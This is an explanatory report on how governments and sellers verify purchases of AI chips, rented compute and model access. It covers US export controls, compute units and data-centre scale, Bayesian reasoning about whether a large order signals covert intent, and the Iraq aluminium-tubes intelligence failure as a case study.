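# Verifying Purchases of AI Compute and Model Access, and Reading Large Acquisitions as Signals of Intent

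## What is bought, who buys it and what could be hidden

AI compute means the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Technology companies, start-ups, universities and governments buy it in very large amounts, as do traders who hope to rent it out. Almost all of these purchases are ordinary business. Governments still take an interest because the chips are dual use. They serve civilian and military work equally well, so owning them does not show what they are for. Verifying a purchase means establishing that the buyer is who it claims to be, that the compute is where the buyer said it is, and that it does the work the buyer described.

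Suppose a little-known company orders 8,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that much of the industry still uses as its standard for comparison. The supplier receives a purchase order, a delivery address, a payment and a request for matching servers and network equipment. It would receive much the same if the company ran a chatbot, were a speculative start-up with no customers yet, or were a front for a military laboratory. The last case would be a covert programme, an AI effort whose owner hides its existence, ownership, scale or purpose from people who are entitled to know or are trying to find out.

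### Chips, rented compute and model access

A buyer who wants AI capability can buy the machines, rent time on someone else's, or pay to use a finished model. These options leave quite different records.

Purchases of chips and servers leave the most evidence, at least until delivery. They produce invoices, shipping papers and customs declarations, and controlled exports also have a licence file. An exporter who wants to send H200-class chips (a slightly older Nvidia generation) to China must satisfy the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what the file must contain. The exporter states the chip's specifications and how many units it has shipped inside the United States, describes the recipient's security measures, and lists remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five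 other places. An American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. After delivery there is less evidence. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that a buyer in China can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can obscure who benefits. The remaining evidence is physical, because large numbers of chips need a building, a power supply and cooling, which outsiders can find on satellite images and in planning permits.

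A customer who rents compute uses chips over a network without possessing them, an arrangement known as remote access, so the rental sends no goods across a border. Tang and Tran note that cloud providers already meter usage for billing and can in principle cut a customer off in real time. A provider therefore has a record of the whole period of use, while a chip seller has only a record of the sale. But the name on the account may not be the actual user's, because a restricted customer can rent through an intermediary.

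A buyer of model access receives no hardware. The buyer sends requests to a model that its developer runs, and pays by subscription or by volume. The developer holds whatever records exist: account details, payments, and logs of requests for as long as it keeps them. A buyer may use the answers directly or collect them in bulk to train a different model, a practice called distillation.

### Two units for measuring compute

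Counting chips is not much use when one chip does many times the work of another, so two units recur in this field.

An H100-equivalent expresses any stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, takes each chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers and divides by that of the H100, which its note *Largest AI Data Center* puts at 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. To get it, one multiplies the speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on:

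1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100.

Dividing a legal threshold by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access, for instance, applies above 12 million TPP, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 758 H100s. The imaginary order of 8,000 chips comes to nearly 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold.

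Both units measure only peak arithmetic performance, so an H200 rates the same as an H100. The H200 has the same processor but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running trained models, as the think tank IFP explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The units also don't show whether the chips are switched on.

### How much ordinary buyers spend

The four largest American buyers expect to put $720–740 billion into capital projects in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the companies' forecasts as they stood in January and in October:

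| Company | 2026 forecast, as of January | 2026 forecast, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending goes to AI chips, but chips and server sites took most of it in the third quarter, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four companies spent $207 billion that quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to spend another $88 billion for the year.

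Figures within these totals also change by large amounts. Microsoft's fell by $5 billion between July and October. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes a report that the company's finance chief attributed lower spending in the quarter partly to third parties delivering capacity late. Sums of this size shift between quarters for ordinary reasons, too often for an outsider to investigate every unexplained billion.

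Data centers have grown along with budgets. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle, owned by Amazon and used by the developer Anthropic, first in November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average of about 800. Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts. The data center figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI thinks about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts.

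Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000, and about twenty of the sites on Epoch AI's list had reached Colossus 1's 2024 size. If an official had set the threshold for investigation in 2024 at the size of the largest cluster then built, it would now cover Google's regional sites in Ohio and Oklahoma.

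The order for 8,000 chips is small by comparison. It is about one per cent of Prometheus and roughly one part in 1,900 of the world's stock. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts that stock at over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026.

### US chip controls since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in August 2022, and that October the Bureau of Industry and Security issued broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, described the aim as closing loopholes and keeping chips critical for military advantage from Beijing. The new thresholds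 covered models such as Nvidia's A800 (Chiao, *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*), and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit beneath them. The government later required a licence for the H20 too and approved only limited quantities. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). By then it had loosened one part of its policy towards China. Since January 2026 officials have judged applications to export chips below 21,000 TPP to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, provided that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay within half of what American customers receive. The Commerce Department has since approved the sale of about 880,000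 such chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

Although the H200 is called "less advanced", IFP estimates that it is almost six times as powerful as an H20. In December 2025, chips of its generation still supplied most of the computing power in 18 of the 20 largest publicly documented clusters. If all 880,000 chips arrived, they would exceed the capacity of the Prometheus site as it stood in May. But approval doesn't guarantee delivery, and Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing lets foreign chips in selectively.

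Before the change of January 2026, finding an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence of smuggling. Now the chip may have been imported under a licence, so someone has to look up which shipment it came from.

### Four purposes a buyer might hide

*Diversion past export controls.* Diversion is the passing of goods to a user, place or purpose other than the declared one, and it is by far the best documented of the four purposes. The Korea Times describes a suspected ring that federal investigators in Texas broke up in 2025, whose members allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In 2026 US authorities charged three people with ties to a Californian company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer. US authorities are investigating whether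 it routed chips to Chinese companies. Singapore's prime minister has confirmed that its chips never entered Singapore and went to other countries, and Singaporean officials questioned a former executive but did not find enough to charge her. Charges and investigations are not convictions, so the details of each case remain open, but it is hard to doubt that diversion happens. Evidence of diversion does not show what the chips are later used for, since a company that smuggles them may train something as ordinary as a shopping assistant.

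The evidence for undisclosed military use consists of buyers' ties to the military. The Pentagon has identified some of the buyers in the approved sales as having ties to the Chinese military. China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology, makes civilian and military buyers harder to tell apart, as Tang and Tran observe. This is a fairly good reason to suspect a buyer, but it does not show that any particular chip is being used for weapons work. A firm with military contracts can also have a large civilian business that needs far more chips than the contracts do.

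*Breach of an international limit.* This purpose is hypothetical, since no international agreement limits compute or model training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines one arrangement that computer scientists have discussed. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm the notification before granting access. Under such a scheme, an existing stock of undeclared chips, lawful today in most countries, could become a violation.

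A developer might run a secret internal project, training a model that it conceals from its regulator, its partners or its own board. Keeping an unreleased model confidential is normal commercial practice, and it becomes covert only if somebody has a right to know about the model or is trying to find out. Detecting such a project from purchase records is also hypothetical so far, and such findings are likely to be rare because a developer can use chips it already has. Epoch AI cautions, about its own rankings, that data centres can run many jobs at once. A developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents could assign 25,000 of them (5%) to an undisclosed project without buying anything. Employees would be more likely than suppliers to notice, which is one argument for the whistleblower protections that the UN board includes among its verification methods.

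### Who holds the compute, where it is and what it does

Johor, in southern Malaysia, shows why these have to be separate questions. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity there, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. A data-centre operator holds the chips in Malaysia, while a customer in China decides what they compute. For years the US government did not consider this a breach of its export rules, because officials had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An inspector could have found every chip in its declared place under its declared owner without learning who was training what.

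Sometimes outsiders cannot even tell who holds the compute. Epoch AI puts the DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor at 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 but lists neither an owner nor a user for the computing equipment. Researchers may simply have been unable to find this information. Still, a site's location and a good estimate of its size can be public while the equipment's owner and user remain unidentified.

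What the compute does is the hardest of the three to verify. The UN board judges that verifiers could, now or in the near future, establish how much compute there is, roughly where it is and how it is divided between training and running models. It is much less confident that they could verify the models' inner workings, because it finds present techniques inadequate. Purpose is harder still to establish, since an army and a parcel company may train similar models to plan deliveries.

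Diversion involves giving a false answer about who holds the chips or where they are, which documents and site visits can expose. The holder can use chips for military work or a secret internal project and still answer both questions truthfully. Any of the three could matter under a future international limit, depending on whether its drafters choose to count chips, places or training runs.

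## How much a large purchase says about intent

A large order shows that the buyer has money and wants computing power. An observer can only infer whether the buyer is also hiding something, and may mistake a routine purchase for a covert one (a false alarm) or a covert purchase for a routine one (a miss). American intelligence agencies made both errors about Iraq. They badly underestimated its uranium enrichment programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2002 most of them took an order for aluminium tubes as proof that Iraq had restarted it. Both errors concerned dual-use goods, and the reasoning behind them is unusually well documented because investigators later went through the files.

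### Evidence that is cheap to fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence, signals and indices. Signals are things an actor says or does to convey its intentions, and it can easily send them without meaning them. The profile *Robert Jervis* describes indices as aspects of behaviour that are too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. A buyer's statement that its chips will run a customer-service product is a signal, because an honest company and a front company can both write it. The electricity a cluster draws is closer to an index, because nobody can run 100,000 chips without it.

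But an index is evidence of something specific. Power consumption indicates a project's scale and almost nothing about its purpose. Most of the hard-to-fake evidence about AI compute is also about scale, while most of the evidence about purpose comes from what the buyer has written.

Roberta Wohlstetter used the word "signal" differently in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack of 1941. She called any evidence that pointed to the attack a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it noise. She found that American officials had plenty of signals before the attack but could easily pick them out only afterward. With AI compute, the noise is the huge volume of ordinary buying.

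How much the goods themselves reveal about intent depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies, partly by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It calls this distinguishability and judges it by four attributes: whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop them along different paths, whether states deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Warships score high because their large guns and heavy armour distinguished them from merchant ships, so the naval powers could limit battleships in 1922 without sending inspectors to each other's shipyards. Nuclear material scores low because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

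### From a piece of evidence to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of comparable purchases that belong to covert programmes. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a programme is covert than if it is routine. Even striking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable in both cases, which gives a ratio of 1.

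Here is an example in which every number is invented. Suppose that 2% of comparable chip orders belong to covert programmes. The starting odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. An official notices that one order is unusually large. If 30% of covert buyers and 20% of routine buyers order on that scale, the likelihood ratio of size is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5:

0.0204 × 1.5 = 0.0306, a probability of 3%

(To turn odds back into a probability, one divides them by one plus themselves.) The official now finds that the declared user does not exist at its address, which happens with 40% of covert orders and 4% of routine ones. That is a ratio of 10:

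0.0306 × 10 = 0.306, a probability of 23%

A second and independent finding with a ratio of 10, say a payment from a company under sanctions, gives:

0.306 × 10 = 3.06, a probability of 75%

The size of a purchase barely raised the probability of a covert programme. A covert programme became more likely than not only after two strong findings, and even then one in four buyers with both findings would be innocent.

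The result also depends heavily on the base rate. The same three pieces of evidence lead to very different places from different starting points:

| Evidence | Base rate 0.2% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| Size and one finding | 3% | 23% | 63% |
| Size and two findings | 23% | 75% | 94% |

No one knows what share of AI compute buyers are hiding something. Prosecutions for chip smuggling cover only the cases investigators have caught, and buyers may hide things other than smuggling. Two competent analysts can therefore start from different estimates of that share, agree on every finding about a buyer, and still disagree about how likely the buyer is to be hiding something.

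The step from 23% to 75% is valid only if the two findings are independent. Suppose both came from one informant. If he is wrong about the address, he may well be wrong about the payment too, because he has a grudge, someone has paid him, or he has confused two companies. Say that after making the first allegation, he makes the second against 80% of covert buyers and 50% of routine ones. The second finding then has a ratio of 1.6 instead of 10, and the probability rises from 23% to 33%. If he would have made the second allegation whatever the truth, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 23%.

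Repeated reports from one source can look like independent confirmation, as they did before the Iraq war. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the intelligence failures over Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) describes an informant codenamed Curveball, who fabricated his claims about mobile biological weapons factories. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. If an analyst had given each report a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and multiplied 100 of them together as if they were independent, the combined ratio would have been nearly 14,000, enough to raise a 2% probability above 99%. The agencies did not make this calculation, but the commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily briefings, where a series of short articles on one topic looked like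 confirmation even when they all relied on the same source.

### Screening a thousand orders

A government that monitors chip sales has to judge many orders at once and will never examine most of them closely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it screens 1,000 orders, 20 of them covert, using a test that catches 90% of covert orders and wrongly flags 5% of routine ones.

| | Covert | Routine | Total |
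|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Nearly three in four of the flagged orders are false alarms. The test is good by most standards, but 5% of 980 is 49 false alarms, and 90% of 20 is only 18 correct flags. An official who heard only that the test was "90% accurate" might treat each of the 67 buyers as almost certainly guilty.

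Catching more of the covert orders would do little to make the flags more accurate. A test that caught all 20 would still flag 49 innocent buyers, so the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to about 65%. A second check on the 67 flagged orders would raise it further, provided it used different evidence. With the same error rates as the first test, it would leave about 16 covert orders and two or three routine ones flagged. It would also miss about two more covert buyers, for nearly four misses in all. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error would harm the state that makes it.

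### Buyers who expect scrutiny

Real buyers read export rules and can adapt to them, which the discussion so far has ignored. If a government announces that it will examine orders above a certain size, a covert buyer can place several smaller orders through different companies. If officials look for firms without customers, the buyer can acquire a firm that has some.

The invented finding above appeared in 40% of covert orders and 4% of routine ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose the authorities publish it as a warning sign and most covert buyers start avoiding it, so that it appears in only 8% of their orders. The ratio falls to 2. If the share of covert orders fell to 2%, the ratio would be 0.5 and the finding would be weak evidence of innocence, because honest firms that don't bother to avoid it would show it more often than covert buyers.

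The absence of the sign also becomes less informative after publication. Before publication, an order without the sign was noticeably less likely to be covert, with a ratio of 60 ÷ 96, or about 0.6. Afterwards, the ratio is 92 ÷ 96, or about 0.96, so the sign's absence is hardly any reassurance.

Governments can keep the indicators they use in their own analysis secret, but a seller can't look for a red flag (a circumstance that export rules require it to resolve before a sale) unless somebody has told it what the flag is. Publishing indicators also does some good even when it makes detection harder. A buyer who has to split orders among five shell companies pays more, waits longer and risks that employees at any of the five will talk. The indicators that last are those that a covert buyer can avoid only at great expense, which makes them similar to Jervis's indices. Jervis did not treat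 even indices as fixed, and his book also covers how actors manipulate them.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2000 Iraq's arms procurement agency secretly asked a trader in Baghdad to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. Each tube was to be 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. The physicist David Albright (2003) reconstructed the deal in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* from interviews with several of those involved. The trader turned to a company in Jordan. An Australian supplier, by its director's account, found the request on an aluminium industry website and ordered the tubes from a factory in southern China. The price was about $15 a tube, or $900,000 in all, and the parties negotiated by telephone, e-mail and fax, as other importers do. The factory shipped about 2,000 tubes in May 2001, and Jordan seized them at American urging.

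The buyers lied about what the tubes were for. When the Australian supplier asked, the Jordanian company replied that a workshop in Canada would turn them into car parts, and a letter from a Canadian firm supported the story. When Albright later telephoned the man who had signed the letter, he reached the owner of the Jordanian company. According to a passage giving the CIA's side, reprinted by National Review, the Iraqi agent claimed that the tubes were for race cars in Lebanon.

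UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing these tubes through private channels for any purpose, so it would have needed a chain of middlemen and a false letter whether the tubes were for rockets or nuclear weapons. The deception was strong evidence that Iraq was breaking sanctions, but as evidence for a nuclear purpose over a conventional one, it had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

There were two serious explanations. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the isotope needed for a bomb. It argued that the alloy, dimensions, cost and tight manufacturing tolerances all far exceeded what a conventional weapon required. The tubes were also similar in size to those in two old centrifuge designs. Army analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, agreed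 that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident in its view.

The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought the tubes were for a short-range artillery rocket called the Nasser 81. The WMD Commission found the department's case much stronger. Iraq had declared the rocket to international inspectors in 1996, and the rocket's tubes had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as those in the new order. Fourteen countries, including Russia and Switzerland, used that alloy in rockets. An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances, which was more than the price the CIA had considered suspiciously high.

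The tolerances were the strongest part of the CIA's case, since they seemed tighter than a cheap rocket needed. The Energy Department replied that they were looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had required, and that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy someone else's equipment. The tubes would also have needed extensive reworking to become rotors, which made little sense if the buyer had just paid for precise dimensions.

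Even the size of the order supported both readings. According to Albright, the CIA inferred from it that Iraq had a very ambitious nuclear programme and planned a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. The Energy Department calculated that a centrifuge with a rotor as narrow as these tubes would do so little work that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make one bomb a year. Iraq's own prototype from before 1991, with a carbon-fibre rotor, had been four to five times as effective. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country with a secret weapons programme had ever run. The Energy Department therefore thought the tubes were probably for a munition that armies use by the thousand.

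#### Why the agencies disagreed

All the agencies accepted that Iraq could modify the tubes to make centrifuges, and the CIA cited this consensus when it briefed policymakers. But a likelihood ratio compares how probable the order was if Iraq wanted centrifuges with how probable it was if Iraq wanted rockets. The tubes' suitability for centrifuges bears only on the first probability. The second was high, because the tubes were an exact match for a rocket that Iraq was known to build.

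The CIA put much less effort into this second half. In September 2002 it rejected an officer's suggestion to obtain the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The two main rocket analysts at the Army centre did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them within the government a year earlier. Contractors tested the tubes by spinning them at high speed, but the two sides could not agree on what the results meant.

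The political scientist Yarhi-Milo has argued that individual biases and organisational interests influence which indicators observers find credible. Her thesis predicts differences between political leaders and intelligence agencies, but it also partly fits the dispute over the tubes, which was between agencies. The Energy Department's laboratories had first-hand knowledge of centrifuges and recognised how badly these tubes would perform in them. CIA analysts had been looking for a centrifuge programme for years and focused on the possibility that the tubes could be used in one.

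The more serious fault was that analysts let nothing count against their theory. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the Army centre called the claim a poorly disguised cover story, and the CIA told senior officials much the same. Under Bayes' rule, if an Iraqi admission would have raised the probability of a centrifuge programme, a denial must lower it, if only slightly. Analysts could reasonably have ignored the denial, on the grounds that Iraq would have issued it in either case, but they could not reasonably count it as support.

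In October 2002 the agencies combined their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of American intelligence assessment. Most of them judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and cited the tubes as compelling evidence. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. It was right about the tubes but wrong about the programme, and the commission criticised its reasoning as well.

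Albright objects to the voting procedure itself, which gave about ten agencies one vote each even though most had no centrifuge expertise. When several agencies defer to the same two or three groups of specialists, counting their votes overstates the evidence, as does counting the hundred reports from Curveball, who was a single source.

#### What inspectors found before and after the war

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, returned to Iraq in late 2002. In its first two months it carried out 139 inspections at some 106 locations, and the tubes were a main subject (UN News, 2003). In mid-February the IAEA was still investigating, and Iraq had promised samples from prospective suppliers. On 7 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, the agency's head told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

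His statement, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, also explained the puzzling tolerances. Iraqi engineers had set the first ones before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. The copies worked badly, the project then stalled for long periods, and each committee that tried to revive it changed the specifications again. The inspectors had learned this from design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and interviews with the staff, and could not have learned it from tests on the tubes alone.

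In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee similarly found that the information available to the agencies had indicated all along that the tubes were for rockets (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The committee also found that the CIA had wrongly said the tubes' dimensions matched a 1950s centrifuge design, and that its first account of the spin tests was misleading. The Robb-Silberman commission later endorsed the senators' description of the Army centre's work as a "serious lapse". It emphasised that the suitability of the tubes was a technical question that the agencies could have answered at the time.

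After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons programmes. Its *Nuclear* volume (2004) concludes that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and that the group found no concerted effort to restart it. According to the WMD Commission, the group judged that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The group also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 millimetres across, a better diameter for a centrifuge, and was using them up in the rocket project, which bears directly on intent.

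The rocket explanation still left some details unexplained. In the last months before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories, so why did it keep trying to import precise ones? The survey group attributed this to bureaucratic muddle and to engineers' fear of a demanding boss. That is plausible, but one can find a similar explanation for almost any anomaly. According to Arms Control Today, the group's head later testified that the tubes were solely for conventional rockets, which is firmer than the wording the commission quotes from the report. Real purchases have details that are hard to explain, and an analyst who expects every part of an innocent order to make sense will raise many false alarms.

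### The programme missed before 1991

The tubes alarmed more people than they otherwise would have because the same agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. Iraq did have one, and the Iraq Survey Group reports that it employed several thousand people by the time it ended a few months later.

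Iraq was pursuing several methods of uranium enrichment at once. In late 1987 it began building a large plant to separate uranium isotopes with magnets. From August 1988 German engineers supplied it with European centrifuge designs, and European companies signed contracts for key manufacturing equipment. Iraq had also bought uranium abroad, declaring some purchases to the IAEA and hiding others. Outsiders knew that some centrifuge work existed, but not where most of it was or how far it had gone. Coalition aircraft did not bomb the main centrifuge research site during the 1991 war because nobody had found it. Iraq admitted to the large enrichment programme only that summer, after inspectors confronted it with evidence and seized components.

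The programme was still some way from a bomb. It had produced micrograms of enriched uranium and had one centrifuge running on a test stand. But the agencies had badly misjudged its scale, partly because of how they interpreted a lack of evidence. Finding nothing is evidence of innocence only to the extent that a real programme would have been detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks a programme is as likely as not, and that a concealed programme has a 40% chance of being noticed. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, and the probability of a programme falls only from 50% to about 38%.

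After 1991 analysts sensibly raised their starting estimate for Iraq, and the WMD Commission did not blame them for suspecting a country that had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. They worried more when inspections ended in 1998, though as late as December 2000 they saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps. When the tubes appeared, analysts counted Iraq's history twice. It had already raised their estimate, as it should have, but they also let it decide what the new evidence meant, and concluded that ambiguous tubes were for a nuclear program because the buyer was Iraq. The commission reports that in 2002 analysts feared another surprise like that of 1991, so the earlier miss helped to produce the later false alarm.

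### From tubes to chips

Much of this also applies to AI chips. Export controls put some chip buyers in the position of Iraq's rocket engineers, who had to hide a conventional project because the import itself was illegal. Shell companies and false addresses are therefore good evidence that chips are being diverted, but poor evidence that they are for military use. The consensus that the tubes "could" be used in centrifuges is like saying that a buyer could train a dangerous model on a large order of advanced chips, which is true of every such order.

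The tubes' alloy, width and wall thickness matched a known rocket, so an analyst with the right drawings could have worked out in an afternoon that rockets were the likelier use. An H100, by contrast, has no specification that marks it as military, and an army and a supermarket chain would order it under the same part number. The thresholds in US export rules determine which chips are controlled, but they don't distinguish military chips from civilian ones.

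Military and civilian uses look harder to tell apart for chips than for nuclear plants on each of Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes. The physical goods are identical, and civilian and military developers use them in the same way, in similar buildings. The owner of a cluster can also convert it very quickly by loading a different program, with no new machinery for anyone to notice. In Bayesian terms, observing the hardware gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 on the question of purpose.

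Their other variable is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector learns by accident. Nuclear technology has few uses, so a state can open an enrichment plant to inspectors without exposing much about its tanks or its car industry. When West Germany negotiated over nuclear inspections in 1967, it worried that inspectors sent by the Soviets would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but it raised no wider military concern. AI is coming to be used almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe place it in what they call a dead zone, where outsiders need intrusive inspection to tell military from civilian use, and states refuse that inspection because it would reveal too much else. They expect efforts to control military AI to fail for this reason, and suggest that states try to regulate what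 others do with the technology, accepting that they will discover violations only after the damage is done.

That forecast deserves some weight because, in the data behind it, states failed to reach arms control agreements over almost every technology in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons. But AI was not one of the 24 technologies studied, so the forecast depends on classifying it correctly. The forecast also concerns limits on military applications. Under an agreement that only involved counting chips, inspectors would have a much easier job because they would not need to distinguish military clusters from civilian ones.

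The IAEA worked out what the tubes were for by reading design papers and committee minutes and by questioning engineers. Doing the same for a suspicious purchase of chips would require seeing the cluster's training code and logs and questioning the people who run it. Few owners will allow a foreign government to do that just because they placed a large order. Without that access, an outsider has to look for facts about the buyer that would be much more likely under one intent than another, such as whether it has customers, who pays its bills, and whether its building has enough electricity for the chips it has ordered.

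## Testing a chip order against the buyer

The seller, usually a server maker, can check most of these facts before shipping. A 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, relayed by Investor.bg's *Подземната мрежа, която вкарва тайно чиповете на Nvidia в Китай*, reported that Nvidia supplies its data-centre chips to companies such as Dell and Super Micro, which build them into servers and deal with the customer. Nvidia may therefore know less about the final buyer than the server maker.

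*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2025, lists eleven red flags for advanced chips and a set of checks to make on new customers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warns that BIS may treat ignoring a red flag as evidence that the seller had reason to know of a violation. Sellers are also not allowed to protect themselves by choosing not to find out.

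### Ownership

The seller first needs to identify the buyer's owners, up to the ultimate parent company, using company registers, shareholder lists and, for listed groups, stock-exchange filings. A billing address is a poor substitute. Nvidia published its sales by customers' billing location until November 2025, when it switched to the location of their headquarters. The switch showed that another $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales had gone to firms headquartered in China, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, a November 2026 investigation of buyers whose owners are hard to identify from their American addresses.

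RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, and Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military university. Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as American and classes it as a "preferred" partner, which gives it priority access to advanced chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any wrongdoing. Public filings disclose the relationship between the two companies, and a Chinese group may want a share of the American data-centre business for the same reasons as any other company.

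The seller should also look up former names. Aivres, another Californian company, was called Inspur until March 2023, when the United States blacklisted firms in its Chinese parent group, also called Inspur. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. Searching for only its current name would miss the connection. The name change need not have been meant to hide it, since any company would have a commercial reason to stop sharing a name with a blacklisted group.

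Mistakes about a buyer's ownership now matter more. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting by the exporter (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters must also investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. If a seller misidentifies a buyer's parent company, it may wrongly treat the buyer as exempt, and officials may never see a licence application in which they could have caught the error.

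### Age, trading history and money

A certificate of incorporation shows how old a company is, and its accounts and import records show what it has done since. BIS suggests asking whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when the broad chip controls began. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes one such company, ALX Solutions of California, which was founded 20 days after the US began to require licences for the chips it allegedly exported to China. In another case, prosecutors say the defendants ordered chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had no legitimate role in the chip industry.

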